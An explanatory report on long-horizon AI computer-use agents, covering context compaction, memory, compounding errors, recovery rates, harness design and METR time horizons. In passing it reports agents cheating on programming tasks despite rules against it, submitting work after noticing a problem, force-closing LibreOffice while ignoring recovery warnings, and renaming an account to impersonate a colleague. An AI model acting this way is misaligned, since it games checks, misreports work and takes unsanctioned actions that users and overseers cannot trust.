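Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWORLD 2.0* when it made one call per step. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Vision* lists how many tokens Claude uses for images of various sizes. The table shows the total image tokens for an average task if every call returned one screenshot and the harness kept them all. The count for the smallest size is an estimate.

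| Screenshot size in pixels | Tokens each | Tokens for 318 screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| 1280 by 720 | about 1,200 | about 380,000 |
| 1920 by 1080 | 2,691 | about 856,000 |
| 3840 by 2160, shrunk to 2576 by 1449 | 4,784 | about 1,520,000 |

Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a context window of 1 million tokens for the model. GPT-6 Astra has a slightly larger window, but OpenAI limits the input to 922,000 tokens. The screenshots from one average task, taken at 1920 by 1080, would nearly fill either window. Adding the text Opus 4.7 wrote, about 150,000 tokens per task, would bring the total to just over a million.

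Smaller screenshots and batched actions both leave plenty of room in the context window. Claude Opus 4.8 took 103 steps per task with batching, so one 1920 by 1080 screenshot per step would use about 277,000 tokens. But these are averages, and an attempt that used all 500 permitted steps would use 1.35 million tokens for screenshots at the same rate.

Shortening the record can save money even when all of it fits in the model's context window. Each prompt repeats the earlier ones, so over 318 steps the model would process the first screenshot 318 times, the second 317 times and so on. The total would be 50,721 images, or about 136 million tokens at 1920 by 1080. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens of input that its servers have recently processed and stored. If Astra used as many tokens per image as Claude, rereading the screenshots would cost at least $136, while a person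 paid $30 an hour would earn $48 for the median task. OpenAI also doubles its input prices for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, about 100 of these screenshots.

Harnesses also shorten the record to protect accuracy. Models tend to make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt, according to research cited by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They say harnesses usually shorten the record when it fills 90% to 95% of the context window, but *Slipstream* (2026) describes harnesses that shorten it much earlier to avoid losing accuracy.

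### Finding a passage and keeping a record up to date

The newest models are very good at finding a particular passage in a long prompt. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the prompt is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, called needles, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI reports scores for the version with eight needles.

| Length of prompt | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
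|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 96.3% | 73.8% |

This is a large improvement, but MRCR tests only part of what an agent needs on a long task. Its questions specify what to look for, each answer is in one place, and nothing later in the conversation changes it. During a task, the agent usually has to realise for itself that something it read earlier matters now.

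Suppose a manager sets a spending limit of $5,000 at step 10, raises it to $8,000 at step 80 and restores the old limit at step 200. An agent that searches its record for "limit" will find all three messages, but it must still work out which one applies and correct any orders it approved in the meantime. Keeping a running total is even harder because the agent must count every purchase exactly once, and it could get the total wrong even if it can quote any message in the conversation.

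In the purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents often failed to correct early decisions after the rules had changed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing the original request. The MRCR scores don't measure this ability.

### Dropping old screenshots

The simplest way to save space is to replace older screenshots with a short placeholder and keep the written record of what the agent did. The agent loses anything it saw but didn't write down, such as a price on a page it visited twenty steps ago. Unless the page has changed, it can often go back and look again, though this takes a few extra steps.

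It is unclear how many screenshots an agent should keep. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), by Huawei's openJiuwen team, describes a harness that kept the last three and did better than versions that kept one or all of them, but those versions also lacked other aids.

Discarding old material can work well. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) in which coding agents solved about as many problems when the harness blanked out old tool outputs as when a model summarised them, and at lower cost. They also cite a report from Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% on an internal search test. Both results come mainly from text-based tasks, and a coding agent can reopen a file more easily than a desktop agent can return to an earlier screen.

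### How much compaction loses

To compact a session, the harness usually has the agent's own model write a summary, then opens a new context window with that summary and an instruction to continue. A good summary briefly records the main facts and decisions. The agent loses anything left out unless it can find it elsewhere.

Two experiments from late 2026 give very different impressions of how much this matters. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They interrupted a successful attempt a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had a model summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across the 12 models that wrote summaries,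 and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

Salle and colleagues gave agents long research and programming tasks, such as reproducing a machine-learning paper, and varied how often the harness compacted the record. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per attempt with a threshold of 160,000 tokens, and had at most two with a threshold of 380,000. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at both thresholds. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model tested, scored 38% on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 60% at 260,000 tokens and above.

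The experiments' designs probably explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues required very short summaries even for the software repairs. The history before the interruption in those tasks averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, which no real harness would have needed to shorten. They also limited the agent to the number of actions the original attempt had taken after the interruption. An agent with its full history might sometimes exceed that limit too, so compaction may not explain every failure. The agents in the other experiment had hours to work and could recover much of what they had lost by rereading their own files.

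Where an agent's progress is stored seems to matter a great deal. In *CompAct-Bench*, agents did better on software repairs but worse on web searches the later they were interrupted.

| Point of interruption | Software repairs completed | Web searches completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.0% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 34.6% |

An agent can inspect a half-finished repair in the code, but the findings of a web search may exist only in the agent's context. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues restarted the repairs without the history or a summary. From the 75% point, the agent completed 71.9% of them if it had the partly repaired code and 15.6% if it started over from the original code. The saved work therefore accounted for most of the success, and the summary added about 14 percentage points.

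Desktop work is a mixture of the two. In the expense claim, a half-completed form would still be on the website after compaction, but the agent's reason for choosing one receipt over another might be lost. The office tasks in *CompAct-Bench* are probably closest to this kind of work, and the agent finished only 32% of them on average. This figure is rough because it comes from 25 tasks in a private test.

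### Other ways to compact, and the rules that disappear

Salle and colleagues also tried four changes to ordinary compaction at the 160,000-token threshold. The table shows the scores on reproducing papers.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary by the same model | 59% | 38% |
| Clear old tool outputs as well | About the same | About the same |
| Save the full history to a file as well | About the same | About 24% |
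| Remove the model's earlier reasoning before summarising | 43% | About the same |
| Have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary | 43% | 18% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well with all five methods, and none of the changes clearly improved on the ordinary summary for any model. Each score comes from at most six attempts across three papers, so only the larger differences mean much. But a method that doesn't hurt one model's scores can evidently lower another's, so a company considering a cheaper summariser should test it with the model that will read the summaries.

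Task scores can also fail to show when summaries drop rules the agent was given. In one set of programming tasks, the instructions contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules. By the tenth, this had risen to 1.93, because each summary drew on the one before and nothing restored a missing rule. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. The agents that cheated had started doing so before the first summary, so the omissions did not cause them to start.

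Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, where the summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 requirements. They omitted 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what the user wants from a half-built program, but not that the user told it to leave a certain folder alone.

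This is a serious problem for office agents, because "don't send anything until I've checked it" is an instruction of the second kind. A harness can largely avoid the problem by copying the user's original instructions word for word into every new window, as Chen and colleagues did. It would also have to identify and copy any rules given later.

### Notes, searchable records and other agents

An agent can also write notes in a file as it works. A note preserves an exact figure through any number of compactions, and the agent can update it when something changes. But the agent has to predict which facts it will need. If it forgets to update a note, it may later trust an old figure over a newer message.

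An agent can misjudge which details it will need later, so it helps to keep the earlier record searchable. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a system for Codex that combines a searchable record with notes. GPT-6 Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing the same details into a single summary. It can also search its earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. A user's summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, adds that Codex keeps the active context within a token budget and can open a new window to continue from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

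The design makes sense, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how much it helps. The closest controlled evidence comes from Salle and colleagues' experiment, in which a full-history file did not raise scores. This is possibly because an agent has to suspect something is missing before it will look, and a summary that omits a rule usually gives no sign that the rule existed. Notes might help if they at least mention what the earlier record contains, and Astra may be better at searching than the older models in that experiment.

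An agent can also hand part of the task to a second agent with its own context window. Suppose the second agent reads forty receipts, each a 1920 by 1080 image, and returns a table of dates and amounts. The receipts would use about 108,000 tokens of the second agent's window, while the table might use 1,000 tokens of the main agent's window. However, the main agent can't notice a detail that the table leaves out, and it has to pass on every rule that affects the work. If both agents edit the same form, they may overwrite each other's changes.

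Delegation should be most useful when the answer depends on nearly all of a long input. Salle and colleagues cite an agent using GPT-5 and compaction that scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research test, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line matters. Recursive Language Models, in which a model examines a long input with code and sends parts of it to further calls of itself, outperformed the compaction agent. But such tests supply the long input at the start, whereas a desktop agent builds up its record as it works. Salle and colleagues leave a direct comparison of delegation and compaction on long agent tasks to future work.

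### Memory between sessions

Agents can also keep notes for use in later tasks. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that when a Codex session has been idle for long enough, Codex extracts useful information from it, such as the user's preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. It saves this in files on the user's computer and adds it to the context of later sessions. The feature is off by default, and OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in instruction files or other documents instead.

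A stored note changes only the model's prompt, whereas learning in the usual machine-learning sense adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Suppose an agent discovers that a claims website deletes unsaved entries after ten minutes. With a note, it can use this fact the next day, and the user can read, correct or delete the note. But the note takes up space in the context window and has no effect if the harness fails to load it. Training the same fact into the weights would make it available without a note, but would require a training run, could affect unrelated behaviour and would be much harder to undo. Training would also be a poor way to store one employee's staff number, because many companies use the same model.

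Changing the weights is better suited to general skills, which can include managing context. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models on sessions that include compaction, and rewards them for summaries that help them finish the task. The paper reports gains for two sizes of model. Turning compaction on for models trained without it had mixed results. One score fell from 52.5 to 48.2, while the larger model's rose from 58.3 to 62.5.

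Some evidence suggests that agents can improve over a series of related tasks without any change to their weights. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) extracts reusable routines from earlier tasks and supplies them for later ones. On the web benchmark WebArena, an agent with these routines completed about 50% more tasks than a baseline agent. That experiment used GPT-4, and newer models may already know the common routines, so the gain could now be smaller. Anthropic also says that Claude Fable 5 improves its outputs by using its own notes. In SkillsBench, however, agents did slightly worse with skills they had written themselves, so writing down experience doesn't reliably help.

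A good test of memory would give the same agent the same tasks with and without its memory, and vary their order. A rising score over a series of tasks would not be enough to show that memory works, because the later tasks might be easier. For office work, the test should also include tasks where the old routine no longer applies.

The evidence that wrong memories do harm is mostly indirect and comes from summaries within a single session. Chen and colleagues compared the summaries in failed attempts with the original histories. The summary presented an unconfirmed idea as settled in 56.7% of cases where the agent stopped early with a wrong result, and in 46.0% of cases where it ran out of actions. Among all the failures, agents were 7.3 percentage points more likely to commit to something unverified if the summary contained a factual error. These are correlations among failures, so they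 don't show how many attempts would have succeeded with an accurate summary.

A false entry in a lasting memory could do more damage, because it may affect many tasks before anyone notices. An entry may also become false after the agent writes it, for example when an employer changes an account code. Storing the date and source with each memory would make such errors easier to find, and the agent could recheck the source before submitting a claim or making a payment. Codex keeps supporting evidence from earlier sessions with its memories. It also lets users exclude sessions that involved web searches or other outside tools, which should make false statements on websites less likely to become lasting memories.

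## How small error rates add up, and how agents recover

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of how the others went, and a single error ruins the result. The agent's chance of completing the task is then *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWORLD 2.0*. Over 318 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would complete about 4% of tasks, and one with 99.9% accuracy would complete about 73%.

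Small gains in accuracy therefore matter a great deal on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the longest task an agent can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is its accuracy on each step. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent can handle tasks ten times as long.

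An agent can also improve its chances by repairing its errors. If it has probability *e* of making an error at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is *e*(1 − *r*). If the error rate is 1% and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, that chance is 0.1%, so the agent does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right but can't repair errors. If it repaired only half of its errors, it would complete about 20% of the tasks. This calculation leaves out the extra steps that repairs take and any mistakes the agent makes during them.

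Real results don't fit the model neatly. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the OSWORLD 2.0 tasks when it took one action per step. If every task had taken 318 steps, that would mean about one unrepaired error every 160 steps. But the tasks varied in length, and missed checkpoints on this benchmark tend to cluster in particular tasks.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task. The minutes are those that a person would need, however fast the agent works. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *T*, its chance of completing one of length *t* is

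*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The longest task it can complete 80% of the time satisfies 0.8 = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>, where *t* is the length of that task and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. Solving for *t*/*T* gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32, so *t* is about 19 minutes when *T* is one hour.

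Ord compared the model with results from the evaluation group METR on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord judged, without a formal comparison, that the half-life curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has a second adjustable number (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% of tasks of that length.

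Gus Hamilton (2026) then reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task. The curve is *S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*T*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>, where *T* is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is lower. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls, and put *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much this changes the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

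| Prediction | Constant hazard | Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton's Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's curve, and the two differ widely on very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time) is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, so an office that needs 99% reliability can't rely on either estimate.

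### Why the hazard may only seem to fall

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent completes 50% of the one-hour tasks, so a single half-life predicts that it will complete 25% of the two-hour tasks. It actually completes 41%, the average of 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. The hazard is constant within each task, but nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precise, can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

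Repeated attempts at the same task give some evidence of whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in the example. Zhao applied a more general version of this test to METR's data, and none of several hundred main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling risk. Many suggested a rising risk for the strongest models, but this result disappeared in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

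Even this test assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole chain, but in only 573 of 800 when they began a chain of 48. Most of the difference seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the same steps in a longer chain.

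When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and set the second half as a separate task, its error rate returned to about its level on the short chain. So *p* can depend on the length of the whole task. Splitting a job into parts and checking the result between them may keep *p* high, though arithmetic is only a rough guide to office work.

### Whether one error makes the next more likely

The simple formula also assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect later ones. This is often false on a computer. For example, if an agent saves a file in the wrong folder, later steps that need the file will probably fail too. Sinha and colleagues looked for a less obvious effect, in which a record of past mistakes makes a model less accurate at steps it could otherwise do.

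In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

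To separate the effect of errors from that of a longer prompt, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with an error-free record, so length alone hardly affected them, but errors still reduced their accuracy. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It may occur because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

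Reasoning before each answer stopped earlier mistakes from making later ones more likely. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that reasoned were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because they didn't refer to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while large models that answered directly couldn't add more than six.

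Self-conditioning is probably weaker in current agents, since most of them reason before they act. But an agent halfway through an expense claim can't ignore its earlier work as easily as a model adding numbers can. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They interrupted Qwen3-8B during a task and added failed actions and error messages to its record, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions left. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, but the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more.

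That is a modest effect in a small model. Stronger models also did worse in attempts with errors. GPT-5.1, for example, succeeded in 80.5% of its error-free attempts in ALFWorld and 33.3% of those with errors. But hard tasks cause both errors and failures, so this gap doesn't show how much the errors themselves lowered the success rate.

Removing failed actions from an agent's record may help it recover. When the researchers deleted two failed actions, the success rate rose by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but this also shortened the prompt, which may explain some of the gain. A harness that removes failures should still keep a note of what failed, or the agent may try it again.

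### How often agents recover

Agents repair many of their errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded attempts at desktop and web tasks. Two AI models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked the labels. On OSWorld tasks, the agents recovered from 54.8% of their errors, with a median of two steps from error to recovery. A web agent using GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors. In one web task, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of an airline's departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

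Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors on the OSWorld tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where both made errors. At a 1% error rate per step, these recovery rates would give completion rates of 18% and 34% on a 318-step task. These completion rates are only illustrative, because OSWorld tasks are much shorter and errors in long tasks may be harder to repair.

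Recovering from only some of the errors in a task seemed to help little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. We would expect this if one remaining error is usually enough to make a task fail, though the tasks also differed in difficulty.

After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. They may have learned from the first repair, or some types of error may be easy to fix.

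Other errors go uncorrected for most of an attempt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude label 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents, mostly at research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the attempt, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the attempt's length. In 72% of the attempts, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

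The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

### Ways to catch an error

An agent that looks at the screen after each action can notice a missed click, but it may not notice that the saved file differs from what the program displays. To find that kind of error, it can reopen the file or run a test, such as checking that the amounts in an expense claim add up to the total. A test covers only what its author thought of, and an agent that writes its own test may repeat its misunderstanding in the test.

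Rereading the instruction can remind the agent of a forgotten requirement, but the agent may misread it the same way twice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find this way. Computer-use agents have an advantage here because they can check their beliefs against files, websites and emails.

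A second model can review the work without being committed to the first one's plan, but reviewers are also less accurate on long tasks. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error in the longest quarter of trajectories. False alarms are another problem. An agent with a 1% error rate makes about three errors in 318 steps, and a reviewer that wrongly objects to 5% of the correct steps would raise about 16 false alarms. It may be better to use a reviewer only at a few important points, such as before the agent submits a form.

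Returning to a saved state can undo damage to local files if the agent knows when the error happened. It can't unsend an email, and an agent that repeats its steps afterwards may make the same payment twice. According to the labels in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Judging from the records, independent reviewers and fresh checks of the facts could have addressed most of the failures, but the study didn't test these safeguards.

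### A harness designed to catch errors

Huawei's openJiuwen team built several such checks into a harness for Claude Opus 5. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports a score of 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the benchmark's tasks are seriously flawed, but the 93.5% score suggests that these flaws don't strictly limit agents to 90%.

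Before the task begins, the model checks the files and programs it will need without changing them, loads instructions for those programs and judges whether the task is possible. During the task, the harness tracks things the screen may not show, such as unsaved edits and the number of actions left, and repeats the main facts before every model call. If the same action fails in the same way three times, the harness suggests a different approach. After six such failures, it refuses to repeat the action. After each successful click or keystroke in a chosen window, the harness returns a new image of that window. If it can't bring the window to the front, it reports a failure and doesn't send the click or keystroke.

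The team then removed one part at a time and ran each version once, on tasks where it expected that part to matter.

| Part removed | Tasks | Score with all parts | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | 50, on the operating system and GIMP | 50 | 47 |
| Tracking and reminders, keeping only the latest screenshot | 93, across several programs | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Tracking and reminders, keeping every screenshot | 93, across several programs | 83.2 | 78.1 |
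| Checks after each action | 49, in LibreOffice Writer and GIMP | 49 | 47 |

The losses didn't always have the expected causes. Without the check before acting, the agent still recognised all 14 impossible tasks. Two of its three failures happened because it didn't know a convention in the loaded instructions, such as which folder "the current directory" meant.

Without the checks after each action, the agent lost two points, but neither loss came from an error that those checks would have caught. In one case, the agent had to convert uppercase text to lowercase but changed only the passages written entirely in capitals. It then inspected the saved file and confirmed that it had made the change it intended. Run-to-run variation could explain a difference of two tasks.

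The checks after each action had a clearer effect on cost. Without them, the agent requested a view of the screen 195 times on the GIMP tasks instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The model evidently checked its work either way, and the harness's checks made this cheaper.

The ten-point lead over Anthropic's agent is stronger evidence that the whole harness helps, but it may overstate the benefit on new tasks. The team wrote most of the working rules in response to failures and had run earlier versions of the harness on the same benchmark, so some of the rules may suit these tasks unusually well.

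### How much effort goes into repair

In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents spent little of their effort correcting mistakes. The developers divided each attempt into five-step stretches and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Every model they analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. Verification, a separate category, took up 9.8% overall.

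The percentages alone don't support the developers' conclusion that more monitoring and repair should bring large gains. An agent that makes one error every hundred steps and fixes it in two would need to spend only 2% of its effort on repair. MiniMax M3 spent the most on correction, yet it completed far fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 or the Claude models.

The failures are better evidence of neglect. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. Some attempts to get past a problem created new risks. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

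These figures cover models up to mid-2026, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 divides its effort. The higher scores since then could come from fewer errors, better repairs or both. Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that recovery can improve between generations. On OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 spent far fewer steps on impossible subgoals than MiniMax M3, which suggests that it is better at recognising when an approach isn't working. The share of errors that the newest models repair would be a better measure of their recovery than the share of effort they spend on repairs, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also has less to fix.

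## Task length as a measure of ability

A completion rate depends on the tasks in the test, so an agent that completes 40% of a hard benchmark can be more capable than one that completes 80% of an easy one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring ability by the time people need for the same work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

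Kwa and colleagues work at METR, whose time-horizon chart is one of the best-known charts of AI progress. It is based mostly on programming tasks, so it is less clear how much it shows about agents' ability to operate office software.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first works out how long each task takes people. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other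 in four, the length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. METR estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable human times.

An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and every attempt either passes or fails. Software and staff look for attempts that passed by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

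*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours, and METR's published figures imply that *β* is about 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore 12 × (1/4)<sup>1/0.6</sup>, or about 1.2 hours. The same curve predicts success on 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The half-life model uses a different curve, which would give this agent an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

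The logistic curve would also give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### What the number means

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go and have to look up less.

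A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean an agent can do half of every job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to score. Even within METR's suite, an average success rate of 50% can hide large differences between tasks. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

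Both *OSWORLD 2.0* and METR count a task as long only if its steps depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. By that rule, a series of unrelated OSWorld tasks counts as several short tasks.

METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who know how to program but must first learn how the project works. Suppose a task takes a tester two hours, including 90 minutes learning the project. An employee who already knew the project might finish in half an hour, so an agent that did the task would save the employee only that much time. Comparing agents with these testers is a fair test of ability, since the agents also start without knowing the project, but a horizon probably overstates how much experienced staff time an agent can replace.

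### Growth from 2019 to early 2026

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including the five below.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | 95% range, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
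| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

On the revised suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 on the original. Part of this difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the new ones lowered GPT-4's estimate and raised GPT-5's. However, the recent acceleration doesn't depend on the new tasks. For the period since 2024, the original suite gave a doubling time of 109 days, much shorter than seven months, and the revised suite gave 89 days.

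That March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The software had penalized large values of *β*, which flattened every curve slightly. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models in the table are probably somewhat high.

The corrected estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative, even though the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so imprecise. The model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

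### The 16-hour limit

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks too hard for the agent as well as tasks the agent can do. But the 1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

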